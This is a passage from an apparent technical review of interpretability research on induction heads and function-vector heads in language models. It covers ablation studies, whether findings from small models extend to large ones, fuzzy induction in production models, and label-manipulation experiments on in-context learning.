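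They did not run ablations on their larger models, partly because of the computation required. They estimated that it grows as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. This assumes that the number of heads grows as $N^{0.33}$ and that testing each head takes computation proportional to $N$. The assumption about heads seems optimistic for their own models. Their model with 13 million parameters has 32 heads and their model with 13 billion has 1,600, which is fifty times as many instead of ten. Testing every head in the larger model would therefore take about fifty thousand times as much computation as in the smaller one, rather than ten thousand.

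Even a perfect ablation shows only that a head matters, and the explanation of what it does could still be wrong. The Redwood Research replication tested the explanation by substituting idealised attention patterns. If $L$ is the model's loss, the share of a head's contribution that such a pattern recovers is

$$\frac{L_{\text{head removed}} - L_{\text{ideal pattern}}}{L_{\text{head removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

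For example, if removing a head raised the loss from 3.00 to 3.20 and the ideal pattern brought it down to 3.07, the pattern would recover 65 percent of the increase. Redwood found roughly this percentage for the induction head with matches on a single token. Redwood called the denominator, 0.20 in this example, the "loss difference", but it compares two versions of a model and is unrelated to token-loss difference. The replacement did not change the heads' copying weights, so the unrecovered part must come from where the induction head attends.

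### Early tests in larger models

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, which had 66 billion parameters and was then the largest openly available model of its kind. It has 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608 in total. Testing each one separately on 14 tasks, with zero, one and five examples, would have taken nearly 200,000 evaluations. They estimated each head's importance from gradients instead:

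$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,a_h^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

Here $a_h$ is the head's output and $L$ is the loss on the correct answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the output were zero. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute it for every head. The approximation is most accurate for small changes, but removing a head may not be a small change.

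The researchers then removed heads in steps of 10 percent, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70 percent of the heads were gone. The model was much more sensitive to losing its MLP blocks. With examples in the prompt, its accuracy began to fall sharply after only 10 percent of the blocks were removed.

A small set of heads in OPT-66B scored highly on both prefix matching and copying, and these overlapped with the heads that mattered for the tasks. Bansal and colleagues took this as evidence that induction heads do more than literal copying. But they never removed the induction heads as a group, so their evidence for the link is the overlap. The model's total prefix-matching score also began to drop steeply once 40 percent of the heads had been removed, well before accuracy did, which suggests that the tasks did not need all of the model's prefix-matching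 ability.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed attention heads from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 percent with those heads' average outputs on ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

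Some of the tasks used meaningless labels, so that the model had to learn them from the examples. In one, "Foo" marked letter sequences such as "X H X H" and "Bar" marked random ones. In another, "Foo" marked a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The examples never repeated a word pairing of the same kind from the question in a way that would let the model succeed by literal matching. For "mango shark", for instance, they could not include "mango monkey". These are some of the accuracies for Llama-3-8B:

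| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

Removing ten of the 1,024 heads thus brought the model's accuracy on the repeated letters near chance. Removing 1 percent of the heads in InternLM2-20B had a smaller effect, lowering its accuracy on that task from 88.1 to 73.4 percent.

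Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. In Llama-3-8B, removing 1 percent of induction heads cut this gain by 63.8 percent when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 percent. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads eliminated the gain.

The researchers also tried leaving the heads in place and blocking them only from attending to the tokens that induction would select. For word pairs, these were any tokens that had followed a word of the same category. With 3 percent of heads blocked, Llama's accuracy on two-label word pairs fell to 82.2 percent, so induction by category explained a little over half of the damage from full removal. In InternLM2-20B, blocking usually did more harm than removal, and the researchers conclude that its heads depend on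 this attention pattern. Another possible reason is that a blocked head must attend to something else and may then copy the wrong information, whereas a removed head is replaced by a harmless average.

These results show that heads with high prefix-matching scores can be essential, including for patterns looser than exact repetition. They don't show that these heads are essential for few-shot learning in general, because the right answer was always one of the labels in the prompt, which copying heads are well suited to supply. Crosbie and Shutova point out that removing one part of a model cannot reveal whether other mechanisms also contribute.

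### Function-vector heads

By 2024, function-vector heads were another candidate for the attention heads behind in-context learning. Two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, had found that a model's activations contain a compact representation of the task shown in its prompt. Todd's group called this representation a function vector, and function-vector heads are the heads whose outputs make it up. Adding the function vector for antonyms to a model's activations can make the model produce an antonym without any examples in the prompt.

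Yin and Steinhardt set out to determine which type of head few-shot learning depends on. They studied twelve models: seven from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion. To find induction heads, they measured attention on repeated strings of 50 random tokens. To find function-vector heads, they followed a procedure from Todd's group:

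1. Give the model prompts with ten correct examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, big: small, wet: dry", and record each head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers, as in "hot: dry, big: cold, wet: small", so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

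If $\tilde P$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer and $\bar a_h$ the head's average output for the task, its score is

$$p(y \mid \tilde P,\; a_h = \bar a_h) - p(y \mid \tilde P)$$

averaged over prompts and tasks. A high score means that the head's output alone can tell the rest of the model something about the task.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the twelve models, none of the top 2 percent of heads by induction score were in the top 2 percent by function-vector score, and in the other five the overlap was between 5 and 15 percent. But the two scores are correlated. In most of the models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score. A researcher who removes the top 10 percent of heads by induction score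 will therefore also remove many function-vector heads, and may attribute the damage to the loss of induction alone.

To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt spared any head in the top 2 percent by function-vector score when they removed induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. They removed between 1 and 20 percent of heads at a time and tested the models, using ten examples per prompt, on 19 tasks that they had not used to compute the function-vector scores.

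Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but removing function-vector heads hurt it even more. With exclusion, removing induction heads had almost no effect, and in models with more than a billion parameters it hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of removing the two types of heads widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two effects were similar, but its function-vector scores were so low that it may have been too small to form function-vector heads properly.

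This is good evidence that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on heads with high function-vector scores. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because the function-vector score measures how much a head helps a model answer few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. One would expect the function-vector score to be better at picking out heads that matter for few-shot prompts, even on new tasks. That could explain why removing function-vector heads did so much harm, but not why removing pure induction heads did so little.

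The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. In their tasks, the answer was always a label from the prompt, whereas Yin and Steinhardt averaged over a wide mix of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt themselves point to the overlap between the heads and to the use of small models in some earlier work, but they consider the choice of measure the most important difference.

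### Why loss and accuracy point to different heads

Yin and Steinhardt got the opposite result when they repeated the experiment with token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads. The main mechanism therefore appears to be induction heads if only token-loss difference is measured, and function-vector heads if only few-shot accuracy is.

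*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeated the test with exclusion in three new models, each trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers. The second began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third reached the same depth by running one block of eight layers twice. All three showed the same split between the two measures.

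The study also measured how much the loss rose at each position in the text after removing 9 percent of the heads. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount after the first few tokens. Removing induction heads raised it only slightly at first and more at later positions, as one would expect, since a longer text contains more to copy.

This explains why the two measures disagree. Suppose that removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at both token 50 and token 500, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 at token 50 and 0.20 at token 500. By the formula above, removing function-vector heads leaves the token-loss difference unchanged, while removing induction heads lowers it by 0.15. Induction heads would seem more important by this measure, even though removing them raises the loss less at both tokens. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter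 model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads throughout the 4,096-token context. The fall in token-loss difference shows that induction heads matter more as a text goes on, but not that they matter most for predicting its later tokens.

The other two models relied more on induction heads for both measures, and late in the text induction heads became more important than function-vector heads. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that already did induction before the model began to grow. How much a model depends on induction heads therefore varies with how its layers were formed, even among models of the same depth trained on the same text.

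### Heads that oppose or replace one another

A group of heads can appear unimportant because its members have opposing effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* examined heads that respond to the labels in a prompt, in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four pairs of digits, each pair labelled A or B under a hidden rule, and the model had to label a fifth pair. The study calls the heads that supported the right label "writers" and those that supported the wrong one "cancellers".

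The table shows how removing each group changed the model's preference for the right label, measured as the difference in log-probability between the two labels:

| Model and type of rule | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, comparing digits | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1B, comparing digits | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| 1B, divisibility of the sum | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |

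Removing only the cancellers raised the smallest model's accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 percent. Removing both groups together would hide this effect and make the heads appear to do nothing. The models were poor at these tasks to begin with, and cancellers may be less common where a model performs well. In the 410-million-parameter model, a group that acted as cancellers on one of the digit tasks helped the model produce correct antonyms, so cancellers aren't simply defective.

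Other heads may also compensate for a missing one by doing more of its work. The same study cites experiments on this effect by McGrath and colleagues and by Rushing and Nanda. Compensation makes a head look less important than it is in the intact model, so the result for pure induction heads is harder to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads. If few-shot accuracy stayed the same, the model might not have been using its induction heads for these tasks, or other heads might have compensated for their removal. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases. Accuracy did fall when they removed function-vector heads and left the top induction heads in place, which shows that function-vector heads are harder to replace.

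Training can affect how much removing attention heads harms a model's performance. Sabry and Belz infer that the strings they added to the training text spread induction over more heads, which would explain why removing the strongest induction heads did less damage to models trained on that text. Because they chose heads by induction score, some of the damage may have come from removing heads that also carry function vectors.

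### How the two kinds of head are related

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training, using eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and strengthened until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise about when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong, and kept rising.

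Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this account, a model first learns the simpler mechanism, then replaces it with a more effective one. This fits the order in which the heads appear and the fact that function-vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers, where a model can do more complex processing. It doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. Yin and Steinhardt suggest suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. HAPAX comes close to this test, and function-vector heads did develop, so strong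 copying does not seem to be a necessary first step. But some prefix matching survived in those models and could have served the same purpose.

The other conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention is divided among several functions, not because they have stopped doing induction. The main evidence against this is that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does considerable damage. If the heads mattered because of the combination, those with low induction scores should be less important.

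Later work suggests that the two mechanisms may be closer than the induction score implies. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5". It describes a circuit with the same structure as induction, except that its heads pass on a function, "add one", instead of a token. Each head contributes a different part of the function. The paper reports signs of the same mechanism in two Llama models and one Mistral model.

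*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested the connection in Google's Gemma 2-2B on sequences in which the third item repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). The researchers built a function vector for each rule from prompts with ten examples and added it to prompts with none. Accuracy rose from 1 to 86 percent on ABA and from 11 to 89 percent on ABB, while random vectors of the same size reduced it to 0.5 percent. They then removed seven "symbolic induction" heads, which continue patterns of abstract symbols instead of particular tokens. With the function vector in place, accuracy stayed at 89 percent on ABB and fell only to 65 percent on ABA, so the vector could replace what these heads normally contribute fully for ABB and partly for ABA. When the researchers instead removed nine heads that turn the rule into an answer, accuracy dropped to 13 and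 29 percent.

These results cover one small model and two simple rules, but they are relevant to the looser form of induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed. A head that matches abstract patterns may do nothing recognisable on a string of random tokens, so it can have a low induction score. Removing heads with high induction scores would then leave it in place. The small effect of removing those heads in larger models would therefore be stronger evidence against literal copying than against the looser form of induction.

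## Extending conclusions from small models to large ones

The best evidence about induction heads comes from models with a handful of layers, but the hypothesis is about models with dozens. Olsson and colleagues could not read the circuit from the weights of their larger models, and they did not remove heads from them. In their sixth and last argument, they extrapolate from the small models. They argue that small and large models look so similar in their measurements that the mechanism is probably the same, and they describe the strength of this argument as "analogy".

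### The argument from continuity

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In small models, induction heads produce most of the in-context learning.
2. Small and large models look alike in everything the researchers measured. All models with at least two layers go through the phase change, end up with about the same token-loss difference, trace similar paths in the plot of per-token losses and form induction heads.
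3. If the mechanism changed at some size, at least one of these measurements would show it.
4. Therefore, the mechanism is probably the same in large models.

The first premise is solid for attention-only models. In the two-layer model, the only alternative explanation is heads that copy earlier tokens without checking what came before them. This explanation is weak because one-layer models also have such heads but gain much less from context. The premise is weaker for small models with MLPs. In both cases it concerns token-loss difference, so it does not support a conclusion about few-shot learning in large models.

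The second premise is mostly true, but the paper's appendix reports a difference in where induction heads are located. They are in the last layer of the small attention-only models and in the second-to-last layer of the five- and six-layer models with MLPs. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most are in the first half of the layers. A head in the last layer can only affect the output directly, while 25 later layers can process what a head in layer 15 of 40 writes. Two heads with the same prefix-matching score may therefore play different roles.

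Most of the weight rests on the third premise. Olsson and colleagues put it as a question: if something changes between small and large models, where does it change, and why do the measurements show no sign of it? How much this should persuade anyone depends on how likely the measurements were to look alike anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid\text{alike})}{P(\text{changed}\mid\text{alike})}=\frac{P(\text{alike}\mid\text{same})}{P(\text{alike}\mid\text{changed})}\times\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{changed})}$$

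Suppose someone starts with even odds that the mechanism stayed the same, and thinks the curves would look alike 90 percent of the time if it did. Seeing similar curves then raises the odds to 9 to 1 if the curves would look alike 10 percent of the time under a changed mechanism, but only to 1.5 to 1 if they would look alike 60 percent of the time.

The measurements can detect a missing mechanism, since one-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, stand out in all of them. But a large model that gained a second mechanism would keep its induction heads and still go through the phase change, so neither would reveal the addition. Token-loss difference might not reveal it either, because it stays flat as models get larger, even though few-shot gains grow. Yin and Steinhardt found a change of this kind, with function-vector heads mattering more for few-shot accuracy in larger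 models, and the 2022 curves show no sign of it.

Olsson and colleagues also warn that large models often behave very differently from small ones, and that abilities such as arithmetic can appear abruptly as models grow, even while the average loss falls smoothly. Any conclusion about models with more than 13 billion parameters goes beyond the range of their data.

### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

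If induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models, they must do more than repeat text. Olsson and colleagues looked in their largest model for heads that pass the test on random tokens and also do something harder. They present three examples:

| Head | Copying score (−1 to 1) | Prefix-matching score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
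| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The first head behaves as the definition suggests. In a passage of *Harry Potter* whose opening sentences are repeated at the end, it helps predict the repeated names, the phrase "a small son" and then the repeated sentences.

To study the second head, the researchers gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model reads the later versions, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that has the same meaning as the next word. Its attention jumps around instead of moving forward one token at a time, as it would on an exact repeat, because the languages differ in word order and in how many tokens each word takes. The head doesn't always raise the probability of the right word directly, which fits its low copying score, but on balance it favours the correct translation.

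The third head comes closest to learning a task. The prompt was a list of lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on the kinds of words. A month and an animal give 0, a month and a fruit 1, a colour and an animal 2, and a colour and a fruit 3. At each colon, the head tends to attend to an earlier line of the same type. After "January bird", for example, it attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" also contains the word "bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65 percent of its attention from the colons went to the correct positions. A head that attended to earlier labels without regard to the words would put about 25 percent there.

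These three heads show that a head can meet the narrow definition and also do more abstract work, but they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way. The researchers picked them out of 1,600 because they were interesting, and even a very capable head contributes little to the average if it helps only with rare tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore rate this argument as showing "plausibility".

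Nobody removed these heads, so the model might translate just as well without them. Heads often do other things on ordinary text as well, so one that sorts months from colours in an artificial list may mostly do something else in ordinary use. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text, and found that it also connected the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words.

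### How copying could become fuzzy

The looser form of induction, which Olsson and colleagues call "fuzzy", is a nearest-neighbour method. It predicts what comes next from the most similar earlier cases. Such methods improve when they have more cases to choose from, so a head that uses one would predict better as the text gets longer.

The known circuit needs little modification to work this way. Its attention score is close to $x_i^\top W x_{j-1}$, which compares the current token with the one before the attended position. Suppose each vector is a sum of features, where feature $a$ has direction $v_a$ and strength $f_a(i)$ at position $i$. The score then becomes

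$$s_{ij}=\sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\,f_b(j-1)\;v_a^\top W v_b$$

In a literal induction head, the large terms are those where both features identify the same token. If earlier layers have added features for meaning, and $W$ also matches those, then "dog" can match an earlier "chien". A head can also copy a word's meaning rather than the exact token, and later layers can then convert that meaning into a word in the right language.

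Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why one head might do both kinds of matching. Literal copying may be a special case of the general rule, just as translating English into English is copying. Or the head may copy literally when it reads tokens directly and behave more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have computed. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes more sharply between copying one token at a time and copying whole words by their meaning. The second is like a person who knows the word "windowpane" writing it without checking each letter.

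Even if fuzzy induction is common, it would explain less about a large model than literal induction explains about a small one. In translating a sentence, representing "temple" and "Tempel" as the same thing is harder than looking something up, and the attention head only uses that representation.

### The same behaviour from a different circuit

The second premise states that all the models form induction heads, but a head can behave like an induction head and have a different circuit, as the position-based one in GPT-2 shows. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set out both circuits step by step. In the earlier example, with "Michael" at positions 10 and 40 and "Jordan" at position 11, they differ as follows:

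| | Previous-token circuit | Position circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Where the early head writes | Position 11 | Position 40 |
| What it writes | The token before this one was "Michael" | "Michael" also occurred at position 10 |
| What the induction head looks for | A position that follows "Michael" | The position after 10 |
| What it copies | "Jordan" | "Jordan" |

Both circuits predict "Jordan" and would pass the test on random tokens, but removing the previous-token heads would break only the first. The second, the position circuit, requires a model that adds position information to the residual stream. GPT-2 does this, but the models in the 2022 study do not, so studying those small models could not have revealed this circuit.

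GPT-2 may well use both circuits. *Talking Heads* (2024) considers an example of the first, in which a previous-token head in one layer of GPT-2 feeds the keys of an induction head in the next. Li and colleagues also show that a psychological model of how people recall word lists can take a form much like the position circuit, with a slowly changing "context" in place of exact positions.

Induction heads differ even within one model. Saanum (2025) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts where a token had occurred several times with different successors. Some heads favored the most recent successor, some the first, and some took into account what came before the repeated token. The usual test, which uses a repeated random string, hides these differences because every earlier copy of a token normally has the same successor. In ordinary text, where "Mr" may precede several surnames, these heads would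 lead to different predictions.

A forum post titled *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that people often cite the mechanistic and behavioural definitions of induction heads interchangeably. Identifying induction heads in a large model by their behaviour shows that the model copies, but does not show how.

### Room for other kinds of heads

Olsson and colleagues find the shared-cause objection the most compelling alternative, because larger models can contain many more circuits in which one head uses an earlier head's output. Their two-layer models have 144 pairs of heads in which the later head could read from the earlier one, while the 40-layer model has about 1.2 million. Above some size, the other circuits could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. This explanation predicts the same curves, so the continuity argument is not evidence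 against it.

The large models contained at least one kind of head that the small ones lacked. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attend to the right token but lower its predicted probability. Olsson and colleagues call these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and list them among their unexplained findings.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) offers copy-suppression heads as an explanation. When the model is about to repeat a token from earlier in the text, these heads lower that token's probability. Across several architectures, heads that did this more strongly in ordinary sentences also tended to show stronger anti-copying on repeated random tokens. In GPT-2 Small, one head ranked first on both measures. That model has only 12 layers, so the boundary at 16 layers probably reflects the particular models in the 2022 study rather than a general threshold.

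These heads need to find the same earlier position as an induction head, but they use it to suppress copying. They may improve predictions from context by correcting excessive copying. The forum post also reports another group of heads in GPT-2 Small whose behaviour depends heavily on the context but which score low as induction heads. It is unclear what this group does.

### Circuits across a range of sizes

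In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested continuity more directly by comparing circuits instead of curves. They used the Pythia models, whose public checkpoints cover 300 billion training tokens. For each of four simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of connections between heads and MLPs that preserved at least 80 percent of a model's performance. They did this in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and also measured the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion.

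The task they analysed in most detail was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In Pythia-160M, the circuit has three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer later attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

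To check whether larger models used the same steps, the researchers disabled the heads they expected to matter at each one. They compared the effect with that of disabling everything that could feed into the same step:

$$\frac{\text{effect of disabling the expected heads}}{\text{effect of disabling all components that could contribute}}$$

The ratios were generally above 50 percent in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70 percent for the final step. They stayed fairly stable through training, even though the individual heads involved changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, without a matching drop in performance. Most of the models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion.

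This is better support for continuity than similar loss curves, because the researchers intervened on the steps of an algorithm in models of different sizes. Induction heads also served the same function in small and larger models. But the larger models also used duplicate-token heads, which find earlier copies of the current token, while the smallest of these models did not. Larger models generally had larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across tasks.

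The choice of tasks favours this result. Tigges and colleagues needed tasks that small models could do, and all but the weakest model ended up about equally good at them. Training puts little pressure on a large model to develop a new method for a task that small models already do well. Few-shot learning is different, since larger models are much better at it. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms, and that all their models came from one family with the same training data.

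### Tracing features in a production model

Kamath and colleagues extend the comparison to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They expand attention scores into terms for pairs of features, as in the formula above, and look for the largest terms. In their "Aunt Sally" example, neither step of the circuit quite matched the textbook version. The early heads matched first names with titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr", rather than attending to whatever token came before "Sally".

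A second prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary". The later heads matched the final "Mary" with the token after the earlier "Mary", which is literal induction. They also independently matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions. Literal and fuzzy matching thus contributed to the same attention scores, much as Olsson and colleagues had conjectured.

The computation was also spread across many attention heads. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to stop it answering "Sally". They needed fewer than half as many when they held the attention of all other heads fixed, which suggests that other heads normally take over when some fail.

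Luger and colleagues traced a clear case of fuzzy induction in the same model. In a poem with one line ending in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head mainly matches the sound at the end of the current line with a line break that follows a similar sound. It then copies the line break, just as a literal induction head would. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists.

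In the rhyme example, the model finds an approximate match but copies the token exactly. In translation, the model must also produce a different word from the one it finds. The rhyme example therefore confirms the first half of the conjecture, that $A$ can match a merely similar $A^*$, more clearly than the second half, that the model can turn $B^*$ into a different $B$.

Luger and colleagues also found that induction heads in early layers commonly copied literally, while those in the middle layers were often fuzzier. The usual induction score counts only exact token matches, so it does not track the fuzzy heads. The prefix-matching curves of 2022 could therefore have missed a growing share of fuzzy heads in larger models. This weakens the third premise, even though the fuzzy heads support the idea that induction generalises.

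Other heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit the rival explanation better. When the model completes the French version of "the opposite of 'small' is", some heads turn features for "small" into features for "large". When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses heads that check whether the colour and the fruit go together. Neither kind of head works by finding an earlier match in the text and repeating what came next. Kamath and colleagues did not study when such heads form in training or how much they reduce the loss, so it is still unknown whether they are as important as induction heads.

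The term "induction" could become too broad. One head that Luger and colleagues studied helps answer multiple-choice questions by matching "about to give an answer" with "this is the correct answer" and then copying the answer's label. The copying resembles induction, but the head does not match the present case to a similar earlier one. If heads like this count as induction heads, the hypothesis becomes easy to confirm but means little more than that attention moves relevant information.

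### Abstract inference and size

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which copying from the prompt helps little. Each example pairs a description with a word, and the model must give the word for a final description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama-3.1 70B was right 74.6 percent of the time with one example and 88.0 percent with 24.

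The researchers identified a subspace, or limited set of directions, in the residual stream that represents concepts in much the same way from the middle layers to nearly the end. To test whether the model uses it, they altered the descriptions in the examples and then restored only this part of the vector from a run with the original prompt. If $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace, the repaired vector is

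$$h_{\text{altered}} + P\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{altered}})$$

Restoring the subspace around layer 40 of 80 recovered 91 percent of the lost log-probability of the right answer, far more than restoring a random subspace of the same size. Removing the subspace hurt performance but did not destroy it, so the model seems to have other ways to reach the answer.

The effects were noticeably weaker in smaller models, and Xu and colleagues conclude that clean reliance on such a subspace emerges with scale. This is evidence that something important changes as models grow, and the change would be unlikely to show up in loss curves or prefix-matching scores.

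A larger model could run the same kind of attention circuit as a small one and still behave quite differently, because fuzzy induction depends on abstract features and the larger model may have better ones. The symbolic induction heads in Gemma 2-2B make this explanation more plausible, because they show that even a fairly small model can match abstract patterns. But Xu and colleagues did not test whether the heads that build the subspace do any form of induction. Most of the heads that carried information from the examples were in layers 17 to 40. Measuring how many of these heads match earlier, similar descriptions, in models of several sizes, would show whether the circuit stays the same while its inputs improve.

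## Changing the examples in a prompt

When a model does better after a few solved examples, it may have recognised a task it already knew from training, or learned from the examples which inputs go with which labels. Brown and colleagues left this question open in 2020. With a closed model, an outside researcher can only change the prompt and observe how the answer changes, but such experiments can still address the question.

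Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the first task recognition and the second task learning. If the examples are inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $x$ is the new input, a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

$$p\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

If a model's prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt but not on how they are paired, shuffling the labels among the examples would leave its answers unchanged. A model that learns from the pairs would change its answers.

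### Four ways to label the same reviews

Suppose a prompt contains 16 film reviews, half positive and half negative, each followed by a label, and then a new review for the model to label. A researcher writes four versions of the prompt. The first has correct labels and the second has random ones. The third has flipped labels, so a positive review is labeled "negative". In the fourth, "foo" replaces "positive" and "bar" replaces "negative".

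The table shows the expected accuracy of three pure strategies on an equal mix of positive and negative reviews. Label copying here means repeating a label from the prompt regardless of the review. An answer counts as correct if it matches the true sentiment in the first three versions, or if it follows the foo/bar rule in the fourth.

| Labels in the examples | Task recognition | Mapping learning | Label copying |
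|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High | About 50% |
| Random | High | About 50% | About 50% |
| Flipped | High | Near 0% | About 50% |
| Meaningless | 50% or less | High | About 50% |

A model that only recognises the task can't determine whether "foo" means positive or negative, so it must either guess or answer "positive", which is marked wrong.

Ordinary benchmark scores don't show whether a model is recognizing a task or learning it from the examples, because both can produce the right answers when the labels are correct. Flipped labels separate the two best, but real models mix strategies. A score of 50 percent with flipped labels could come from copying labels in the prompt, or from a mix of recognition, which favors the original labels, and learning, which favors the flipped ones. If the same model scores 90 percent with correct labels, copying alone can't explain its results.

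A model could also copy by finding the most similar review in the prompt and repeating its label, which is the fuzzy induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed. A model that did this would match the "mapping learning" column in every row. These prompts can therefore show that a model uses the pairing of inputs and labels, but not whether it has formed a rule or looks up similar cases.

### Random labels

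*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested random labels on six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters (the largest was GPT-3). The tests used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but only six for the two largest models, with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even entirely wrong labels often did little harm. With them, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) kept 97 percent of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions, although it lost nearly 10 points on classification.

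They then tested what the examples did contribute. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. The model therefore seemed to get the kind of text and the possible answers from the examples, and the link between the two mostly from training.

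Random labelling was a milder test than it sounds because it leaves about half of the examples correct in a task with two labels. Several of the models also did little better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

In a reply later that year, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that the averages hid large differences between tasks. They varied the percentage $s$ of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a line to the accuracy $y$:

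$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

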